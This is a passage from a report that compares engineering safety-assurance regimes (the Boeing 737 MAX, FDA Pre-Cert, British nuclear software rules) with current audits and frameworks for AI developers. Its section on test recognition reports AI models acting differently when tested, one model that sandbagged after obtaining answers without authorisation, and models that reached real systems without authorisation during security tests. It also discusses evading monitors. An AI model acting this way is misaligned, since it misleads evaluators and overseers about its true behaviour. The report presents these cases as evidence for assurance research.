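The pair therefore fails 1/s times less often than a single element, and a tenfold gain requires s to be no more than 1/10.

The experiment with coding agents gives a rough value for s. A group of three fails when at least two of its programs do, so an average of 131 group failures means the average pair failed together on 44 to 131 inputs. The lower figure applies if the three programs never all failed at once, and the higher one if all three failed whenever the group did. If every wrong output counts as a failure, the average pair would fail only three to nine times less often than a single program, which is slightly short of the factor of ten even in the best case. If the programs had failed independently, the average pair would have failed together on about 0.15 inputs in a million.

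Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller gain on harder work. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or prompts.

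The same problem appears when models answer questions directly instead of writing code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. In a larger collection of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

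Taking a majority vote among models can be less accurate than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer.

A model is also a poor judge of mistakes it would make itself. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer.

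Shared sources can make models more likely to fail together. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested groups of three models on medical questions. On average, all three gave the same wrong answer slightly more often when they could consult retrieved documents than when they could not.

The results in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) are more encouraging. Models from four different families never agreed on a wrong answer to any of 530 mathematics problems. They did so on six of 198 science questions, two of which were grading errors. In one of the real failures, all four models gave an energy per mole when the reference answer was per gram. This error is much like the wrongly entered pressure limit, and comparing the models' answers could not have revealed it. By the zero-failure rule, the 530 mathematics problems support a joint error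 rate below about 0.6%, which is low enough to be useful for mathematics homework but far too high for a severe hazard.

The correlation between Claude's errors and those of Google's Gemini models depends heavily on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between their error patterns across 62 tasks, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with each other. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), their errors in forecasting real events had a correlation of 0.74, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The two studies may have used different versions of the models, but an assessor shouldn't assume that a pair with different errors on one task will also have different errors on another.

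Tieman and Markou looked for a way to choose pairs of models that fail more independently. They measured how many patterns the texts of 38 models had in common by checking how well a compression program could shrink two texts together. They compared this with the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. After allowing for chance, failures were about half as correlated in the pairs whose texts shared the fewest patterns as in the pairs whose texts shared the most. Differences in meaning had almost no effect. Even the pairs with the fewest shared patterns failed together more often than chance would predict.

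A designer therefore can't claim the extra level just because two models come from different companies. They would need to show that, for the function in question, the second model fails in at most a tenth of the cases where the first fails. Testers can estimate that share for common mistakes, but they would have too few examples of the most severe failures to compare. It is still better to pair a learned component with a simple pressure circuit than with a second large model.

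### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a valve, a language model may recognise that it is in a test and act differently.

Anthropic measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the model had recognised that it was in a test, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on the inner workings of models. The score therefore did not show how the model would behave when it believed a situation was real.

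System cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, now regularly describe related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic and OpenAI cards that report models reasoning unprompted about their graders. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The Claude Fable 5 card reports that the model increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour. The Claude Mythos card describes a case in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score would look suspicious. Højmark and colleagues point out that awareness of a grader does not by itself show that a model is trying to please it.

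Tests provide less evidence about a model's failure rate if the model can recognise them. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90% of them. If it passes 3,000 tests without a failure, only 300 of them provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. At 95% confidence, the result then supports a failure rate below one in 100, rather than below one in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no evidence about real use, however many tests are run.

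Assessors have some ways to make tests harder for a model to recognise. Anthropic made the scenarios in Petri, its automated auditing tool, more realistic for this reason. Højmark and colleagues used training to change what a model had learned about its grader, because some models treated a statement about the grader in the prompt as a sign of a test.

It may also become harder to tell when a model has recognised a test. Assessors often look for signs in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. If a model never mentions a test in its written reasoning, that is now weaker evidence that the model took the situation to be real.

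### What training makes easier

In some ways, an assessor can learn more about how developers trained a model than about how programmers wrote a program. Developers can record the training data and save versions of the model along the way, as OpenAI did with o3. They can also repeat part of the training with one step changed, and Kutasov and colleagues did so with their advice data. When they left out the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, misaligned behaviour in the test rose from about 1% to 19%. When they left out a step that improved the users' questions, it rose only to 2%, within the margin of error.

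Nobody can run such a clean experiment on a team of programmers, because the team can't forget a program and write it again under identical conditions with one review removed. AI developers could therefore collect, fairly quickly, the evidence about individual techniques that conventional software still lacks. But training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most such experiments will cover smaller models or the final stages of training. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and do not know how well their methods will work as models become more capable.

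Developers can also examine a finished model on a scale that would be impossible with a person. They can put it through thousands of situations, change one detail at a time, and inspect its internal activity. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits could catch models it had trained to openly sabotage the company, though a model that hides its intentions would be harder to catch.

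Finally, some AI failures begin with ordinary mistakes that conventional process checks are good at preventing. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models could reach the internet because of a configuration error in another organisation's test environment. A standard check of the network settings before the tests could have kept the models offline.

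That check would not have changed what the models did once they had access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a similar one at the UK AI Security Institute, partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In the institute's test, staff had given the model internet access on purpose.

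The verdicts below apply to large general-purpose models. A narrow component, such as one that predicts the tank's pressure, would come closer to meeting most of the assumptions.

| Assumption | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has specified the intended behaviour | Weakened | Developers describe it in prose, which gives no clear pass mark for most answers |
| Each technique blocks a known way for faults to enter | Weakened | Developers know some of the ways, but new uses reveal others, and training can add faults |
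| Experience shows that the technique works | Weakened | Experiments can measure the effect, but it may not extend to new situations or other companies |
| The assessed element stays the same | Held, for a frozen configuration | Exact copies are possible, but any change to the weights, instructions or tools needs another assessment |
| Separately made elements fail independently enough | Failed | Models from different companies often make the same mistakes |
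| The element does not respond to being assessed | Failed | Some models recognise tests, and this can change their behaviour |

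## What happened when regulators assessed the developer in place of the product?

Tests reveal little about the severe failures of a large AI model, so a regulator might look instead at the company that trained it. Regulators of medical software, airliners and nuclear plants have already decided how much a good developer should count in a product's favour, and they reached different conclusions.

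### Nine companies and 250 measures

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them. The legal framework dates from 1976 and suits devices that rarely change, but software companies expect to update their products often. In July 2017 the agency began a pilot of "precertification" for software that is a medical device in its own right, such as an app that helps diagnose a disease. The FDA would appraise the company, give its products a lighter review before sale, and monitor how they performed in use.

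*The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA's final report, states the plan's premise that consistent and rigorous use of suitable development processes results in safe and effective software. This is close to the stronger of the two views of process evidence, that good process shows that a product is safe.

Nine companies took part, because the FDA needs approval from the government's budget office to put the same questions to ten or more. Its staff met the companies' software engineers, security specialists, clinical experts and customer service teams. From these meetings, a public workshop and the literature, they compiled 250 performance measures in nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (withdrawals of a new release). The FDA learned more from figures showing how well a company's processes worked over time than from its written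 procedures. The most mature companies could cite specific occasions when they had improved a process or a device because of such figures.

The FDA first tested the idea on old applications, replacing some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. It concluded that reviewers should get either a bare statement that the company was precertified or a full report, because anything in between raised more questions than it answered. For new devices, the agency planned to compare its normal decision with one based on a mock file containing the appraisal and a lighter review. Every device still went through the normal process, so the appraisal never replaced a review for a product on sale.

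Few devices were available for the second trial because the FDA had limited it to a legal route for new types of device. Under that route, the conditions set for one device also bind later equivalents from any manufacturer, so conditions written for an appraised company would have applied to competitors that nobody had appraised. The agency also couldn't require participants to provide extra information. They volunteered a good deal, but in forms that were hard to compare. The early appraisals had no fixed criteria, and their results were not specific enough to support a decision about a device.

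In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot, concluding that the approach was not practical under existing law and that Congress would have to change the law. Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, reports that an expert who had warned the agency of this early on felt vindicated.

New legal powers would not have solved every problem. The FDA found that an appraisal could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and it could not yet identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. This is unsurprising, because a company can track its defects carefully and still sell an app that misses a disease. The agency did see a smaller role for appraisals, which could spare companies from submitting the same description of their processes with every device and let reviewers focus on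 what is specific to each one.

With so few devices, the pilot could not show whether companies with better appraisals make safer software.

### Rules that make factories plan

Economists have tested a related idea on a much larger scale. Some laws require a firm to study its own risks and plan how to reduce them, without specifying what equipment to install or what result to achieve. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) gives the example of Responsible Care, a programme run by the American chemical industry's trade association. Managers of chemical plants have to assess possible accidents, write an emergency plan, train staff and tell the surrounding community about the risks. Some recent laws on AI developers work in a similar way.

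In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted planning laws of this kind for toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared those covered by the laws with the rest. The total weight of toxic chemicals released fell more at the covered plants, which were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a production process. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* studied releases from individual facilities, using differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programmes and in what the programmes contained. It found strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution, including a significant effect from a 1990 federal law.

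Unlike the railway and aviation records, these studies have a comparison group. Bennear compared changes in releases, so permanent differences between plants in different states could not by themselves explain the result, though other changes in those states at the same time might. Another weakness is that plants report their own releases. An earlier version of the *Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms* paper points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

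The findings are a good reason to require firms to plan, but much weaker evidence about rare disasters. Plants release toxic chemicals routinely and can weigh them every year, so even a moderate improvement can be detected across thousands of plants. A fall in average releases also doesn't show that any one plant has become safe enough, which is what a regulator has to decide before licensing a reactor or an aircraft.

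### How a compliant aircraft crashed twice

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its work. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), it authorises a company to check designs and test results on its behalf. Once the FAA is satisfied with the company, the company's findings replace many of the FAA's own. Boeing had this authority when it developed the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017.

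The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the fuselage measured a steep angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

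On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 repeatedly triggered MCAS after take-off from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. *Boeing 737 MAX* (Hampton and Daniels, 2021) describes how the Ethiopian crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser, as Boeing had instructed after the first crash, but could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They appear to have switched the power back on. MCAS then activated once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

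As far as anyone has shown, the code did what its specification required with the readings it received. After the second crash, NPR's Domonoske reported that Boeing's chief executive had said MCAS met the company's design and safety analysis criteria. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called the MAX a "compliant airplane" and took its two crashes as proof that the regulatory system was flawed. They also concluded that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements. The code could have followed its detailed specification even if MCAS as a whole broke a broader requirement.

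The specification became dangerous in stages. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, and allowed it to move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Engineers found this movement manageable in a simulator and rated a false activation as a "major" failure, a fairly mild grade. According to Hampton and Daniels, a failure of this grade may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, a rate that a single device can usually achieve. A "major" rating also required software built only to Level C, two levels below the strictest, and no detailed analysis of what would follow if one component failed.

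Flight tests then showed that the aircraft needed help at low speeds too, so Boeing raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original figure. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reports that Boeing did not update its safety assessment to cover this change. Boeing's engineers considered high speed the critical case. They also judged several false activations to be no worse than one, because they assumed that the pilots would put the stabiliser back each time.

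Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. On the Lion Air flight, the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off a false stall warning and several alerts about speed and altitude, and the crew did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had persuaded the FAA that MCAS could be left out of the pilots' manual.

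Even the numerical part of the assessment depended on a questionable step. In some conditions Boeing rated a false activation as "hazardous", a grade with a limit of one in ten million. To meet it, the company multiplied the probability of the failure by a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

A failure probability of one in 10,000 would therefore have been good enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this a non-standard use of a figure meant for choosing test flights.

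### What did delegation have to do with it?

The FAA initially let Boeing's ODA accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and delegated more as the work went on. It first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review but later delegated those too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

The FAA office overseeing Boeing had only 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's ODA had about 1,500. Two technical staff covered each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the work. The review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Employees with a concern had to try to resolve it within Boeing before taking it to FAA engineers.

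But the FAA might have missed the problem even if it had kept the work. Boeing split its description of MCAS across several documents and did not make clear which signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Hampton and Daniels also say that, even before Boeing had an ODA, the FAA would not have directly audited Level C software from an established supplier. Most aviation authorities use delegation, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object to it in general, provided that the regulator stays involved.

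The more basic weakness was that Boeing itself chose the hazard rating that determined how much scrutiny MCAS received. Because Boeing rated a false activation as "major", the rules called for less analysis, a lower software level and less attention from the regulator, so nobody had to look closely enough to discover that the rating was wrong. A stricter software process would have helped little if it only made the code match the same specification more exactly.

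Investigators disagree somewhat about whether Boeing followed the process. The Department of Transportation's inspector general, in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found many places where Boeing's development process fell short of the industry guidelines it had agreed to meet. Boeing also went against its own instructions by relying on pilots to handle the hazard before trying to eliminate it through design. Both accounts describe an unsafe aircraft whose paperwork was good enough for certification.

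The FAA let the MAX fly again in late 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once for each steep-angle event, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

Congress changed the law the same year, in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Hampton and Daniels list several of its provisions:

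- Boeing must undergo an independent review of its safety culture.
- FAA employees may no longer earn bonuses for meeting a manufacturer's certification schedule.
- Supervisors at a manufacturer face civil penalties if they interfere with employees acting for the FAA.

Before the Act, the FAA had alleged undue pressure on Boeing's ODA staff in two cases, which it settled for $1.21 million, according to *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* in Fierce Sensors. The Act allows larger penalties for such pressure, but delegation continues. The inspector general's public record of the audit still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to change the rules for adding new technology to old designs.

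An assessor who relies on a developer's account also needs the developer to be honest. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million criminal penalty to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, after employees had concealed information about MCAS. Tests of the finished product can be compromised too. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that, while the FAA was deciding whether to let the aircraft fly again, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

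### Two kinds of support for nuclear software

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not accept a good developer as a substitute for checking the product. In its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), ONR asks plant operators to justify a computer-based safety system in two separate ways.

The first is "production excellence". The supplier should have followed current standards, run a sound quality management system, and tested every function. People who did not specify or design the system should do much of the checking. IEC 61508 requires largely the same things, and ONR accepts compliance with it as helpful evidence.

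The second is "independent confidence-building", in which a team independent of the supplier examines the final version of the software, preferably with different methods from the supplier's. The team analyses the code, checks whether the specification is adequate, and reviews the supplier's tests. For the most important systems, someone independent of this team should also judge whether its checks were rigorous enough.

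The program in the tank's reworked trip mishandled one demand in 500. A reviewer reading the supplier's records might never have noticed the fault, but testing it in the second part with a few thousand realistic demands would almost certainly have exposed it. ONR recommends such statistical testing more strongly than IEC 61508 does. The independent team also examines the specification, which matters because testers who rely on it can miss its mistakes. On the MAX, such a team would have had reason to ask why one sensor could move the stabiliser and what would happen if the pilots did not respond as expected.

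When a supplier's process has gaps, the guide calls for compensating activities aimed at each weakness, so the operator does not have to abandon the system. Suppose the supplier of the trip never had its code independently analysed. The operator could commission an analysis now, but could not also count it as independent confidence-building. The independent team would have to do something suitably different, such as using another analysis tool. The team must also wait until the compensating work is complete, so that it checks the version that will go into the plant.

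Findings about the product also affect confidence in the process. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the operator has to correct them, re-examine how the supplier worked, establish that there are no similar mistakes elsewhere, and repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system is sound. Stronger evidence from either the supplier's process or the independent checks may reduce what ONR expects from the other, but neither can be weak.

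The guide also limits what an operator may claim. Without a robust justification, the operator should assume that a computer-based system fails on about three demands in ten. Even with the best current evidence, the limit for a single system is one failure in 10,000 demands. Operators can't avoid the first limit by adding up small claims for many lesser systems, because together these should count for no more than a factor of about ten. If the most important functions need two different safety systems and one uses a computer, the other should not.

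### Independence and access

| | FDA pilot | FAA and the 737 MAX | British nuclear regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assessed | The regulator's staff | Largely Boeing employees acting for the regulator | A team independent of the supplier, with the regulator judging the case |
| Access to the developer | Whatever volunteers agreed to share | Good for Boeing's employees, poor for the FAA | Depends on the supplier's cooperation |
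| Checks on the product | Normal device review continued | Tests and analysis that relied on Boeing's assumptions | Separate analysis and testing of the final version |

Nobody independent of Boeing knew enough about the MAX to find the problem, though people within Boeing did. Hiring more FAA engineers would have helped only if Boeing had also given them a clear and current description of MCAS. The FDA's staff were independent, but they had no power to demand records. ONR's approach needs both independence and access, and access can be hard to get when a plant buys a standard device, because the manufacturer may refuse to show the independent team its source code.

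The British approach is the most convincing of the three because independent reviewers examine the product and can catch the developer's mistakes. But the case for it rests more on reasoning than on a measured record, because no reactor will face enough real demands to confirm a failure rate of one in 10,000. The approach also suits systems with a narrow job and a stable design. An independent team can spend months on software that decides when to shut down a reactor, but not on each version of a product that changes every few weeks.

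## What do today's assessments of AI developers establish?

By December 2026 a large AI developer may hold a certificate for how it manages AI, report to regulators in Brussels and California, and publish its own rules on when a model is too dangerous to release. These schemes mainly cover the company and the tests it arranges. None of those in force gives an independent team months to examine each finished version of a model, as British nuclear inspectors would want. The EU's code of practice comes closest, suggesting at least 20 working days for most model tests.

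### Certificates and quality systems

In December 2023, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. According to Elevate Consult's *ISO 42001 Certification Review*, the standard has 38 controls grouped under nine objectives. The organisation writes a Statement of Applicability listing the controls that apply to it, and an auditor from a certification body compares this document with the organisation's records and practice. The organisation either passes or fails, and a company that fails can still release its models.

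Suppose a developer has a procedure for testing whether its models would help someone build a weapon, has put a manager in charge of it, and files the results. An auditor can confirm all of this without deciding whether the latest model's results are good enough. Elevate Consult, which advises companies on certification, says certifiers are still working out how to assess the controls specific to AI.

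ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) has since added requirements for the certifiers themselves. To protect its independence, a certifier may not provide risk management services to a company it certifies, though it may lecture on public courses about AI management, according to a checklist from India's accreditation body (NABCB, *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006*, 2026). Anthropic obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 (AI Governance Handbook, *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*), six months before these requirements came out.

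Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components in some regulated products, to have a quality management system. The system must cover design, testing, data, risk management and incident reporting, among other things. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, reproduces the changes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amended definition of a safety component includes components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A learned model that decides when to close the tank's inlet valve would fit that definition.

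The amendments also postponed the duties on high-risk AI, so nobody has to comply with Article 17 yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but some now begin on 2 December 2027 and others on 2 August 2028, according to ISMS.online's *The EU AI Act August 2026 deadline has been delayed*.

When its duties begin, the EU AI Act will require assessments of AI in many regulated products to cover both the developer's quality management system and the AI system's own accuracy, robustness and other required properties. A system that fails the assessment can't legally go on sale in the EU. The assessor won't always be independent, because manufacturers may assess their own products where product law allows it and they have followed official standards that cover all the AI requirements. The Act has no levels of rigour like those in IEC 61508. A small company may implement its quality system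 more simply, but it has to reach the same level of protection.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released *prEN 18286*, a draft standard for these quality systems, for public consultation in October 2025. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes how the draft turns Article 17 of the AI Act into controls that a company can implement and an auditor can check. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in the draft means compliance with the Act's obligations. He also reports that the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, found in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act. A company therefore can't rely on its ISO certificate to show that it complies with Article 17.

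### Limits that developers set for themselves

Most leading developers of general-purpose models publish a safety framework. In it, the company names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, sets a threshold for each, and states what safeguards it will put in place before it releases a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all follow this pattern.

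A bad result can therefore delay or stop a release, but the developer chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the framework. The frameworks are also incomplete. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) judged that company policies fully cover information security but only partly cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

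The levels in these frameworks work more like SILs than SC ratings, because a higher level usually means that the model is more dangerous and needs stronger protection.

California's SB 53 gives the frameworks some legal force. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping control, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. Developers that materially change their framework have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

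With each new model, the developer also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders took part. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

SB 53 does not set a threshold at which a developer must hold back a model, but a company must respect any such threshold in its own framework. The law also does not require an outside audit, although earlier proposals would have, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties, but legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Even for the smallest company subject to all the law's duties, $1 million is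 only 0.2% of annual revenue.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's rules for general-purpose models go further. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list and has to show compliance another way.

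The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code. Every signatory has to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It adds a safety margin to allow for mistakes in its tests and for safeguards that fail. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards, and assess the risks again.

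This rule against proceeding is the clearest in any scheme now in force, but the signatory still defines the tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code requires an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is, but it allows a word such as "moderate", which two companies could reach by quite different reasoning.

The AI Office can check that reasoning because the signatory has to send it a report on each model, normally without redactions, by the time the model goes on sale. If the office trusts the signatory's good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 working days for the rest. The report has to explain why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation. It also has to include the test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The examples are meant to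 help officials interpret the results, and the office can ask for many more. Five examples without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 45%, at 95% confidence.

Signatories also have to let qualified outsiders test the model. They are exempt if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed the full process, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days, finds nobody qualified. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty. The testers should receive adequate access, including to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its internal activity. All of this testing produces evidence about the model itself.

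Other parts of the code concern the company. Under one measure, a large developer is presumed to have divided responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. This separation is similar in principle to the rules on independent assessment in IEC 61508. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers developers a checklist for the measure and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries.

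Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The FDA had no comparable power over the companies that volunteered for its precertification pilot. Three weeks after the Commission gained these powers, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

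The office may not have enough experts to use these powers well. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 developers, but still wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. The FAA's Boeing office had 45 staff for a single manufacturer and fell short.

### Grading the auditor's confidence

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to examine AI companies in much greater depth. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads AVERI, a nonprofit institute that campaigns for such audits. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported its launch in January 2026. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

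| Level | Length of audit | Main access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, plus some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out, anything the company hides |
| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of training and test logs, safety documents, staff interviews, the model without its safeguards | Negligence, selective reporting of good results, practice that departs from policy | Problems in areas not sampled, long-running concealment |
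| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and safety decisions | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take the company's word for. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says about itself. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. AAL-3 assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest. AAL-4 is meant to convince even someone who expects the company to cheat.

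Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best.

The levels grade the auditor's confidence in its conclusions, not the developer's safety. An auditor could finish an AAL-3 audit highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. An SC rating also expresses confidence, but always in a favourable conclusion, so SC 3 is good news about a controller. A customer cannot tell from "AAL-3" alone whether a developer is careful, but could easily assume that it is, especially since most published findings would be favourable because companies would often fix problems before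 the auditor published the results.

The two schemes also differ in scope. An SC rating covers one element and one function, while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company. An audit of a well-behaved public model can miss an internal model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. A safe model can also become dangerous when someone gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. IEC 61508 deals with this problem by limiting the claim to stated conditions. Brundage and colleagues instead widen the audit, which makes more sense for a company that changes its products every few weeks but makes the conclusion harder to apply to any one use of a model.

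The paper's example of an early AAL-1 audit is a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The paper also mentions an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. Both reviews predate the paper. It found that outside evaluators typically had no more access than ordinary customers, looked at a model only once, and depended on the developer's goodwill. Some of its authors have an interest in changing this, since they work for organisations that already assess AI models, including METR. But their account of how little outsiders can see is consistent with SB 53, which doesn't require audits.

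In an interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed what they called the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines behaved differently during emissions tests. An AI company might deliberately build a model that behaves differently when tested. A model that recognises tests could also do this without anyone at the company intending it, and honest answers from the staff would then not reveal it.

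Outsiders can compile a scorecard without the company's cooperation. For its index of AI developers, the Future of Life Institute (2025) checked what eight companies had published against the measures in the EU code, and listed safety frameworks for five of them. Reviewers use comparisons like this to grade each company. The method makes it easy to see what each company has promised, but a company could improve its score by writing a better policy that its staff then ignore.

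### How the schemes compare with an SC rating

| Scheme | Named element and function | Prescribed techniques by level | Independent assessor | Conditions of use | Limit on claims or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
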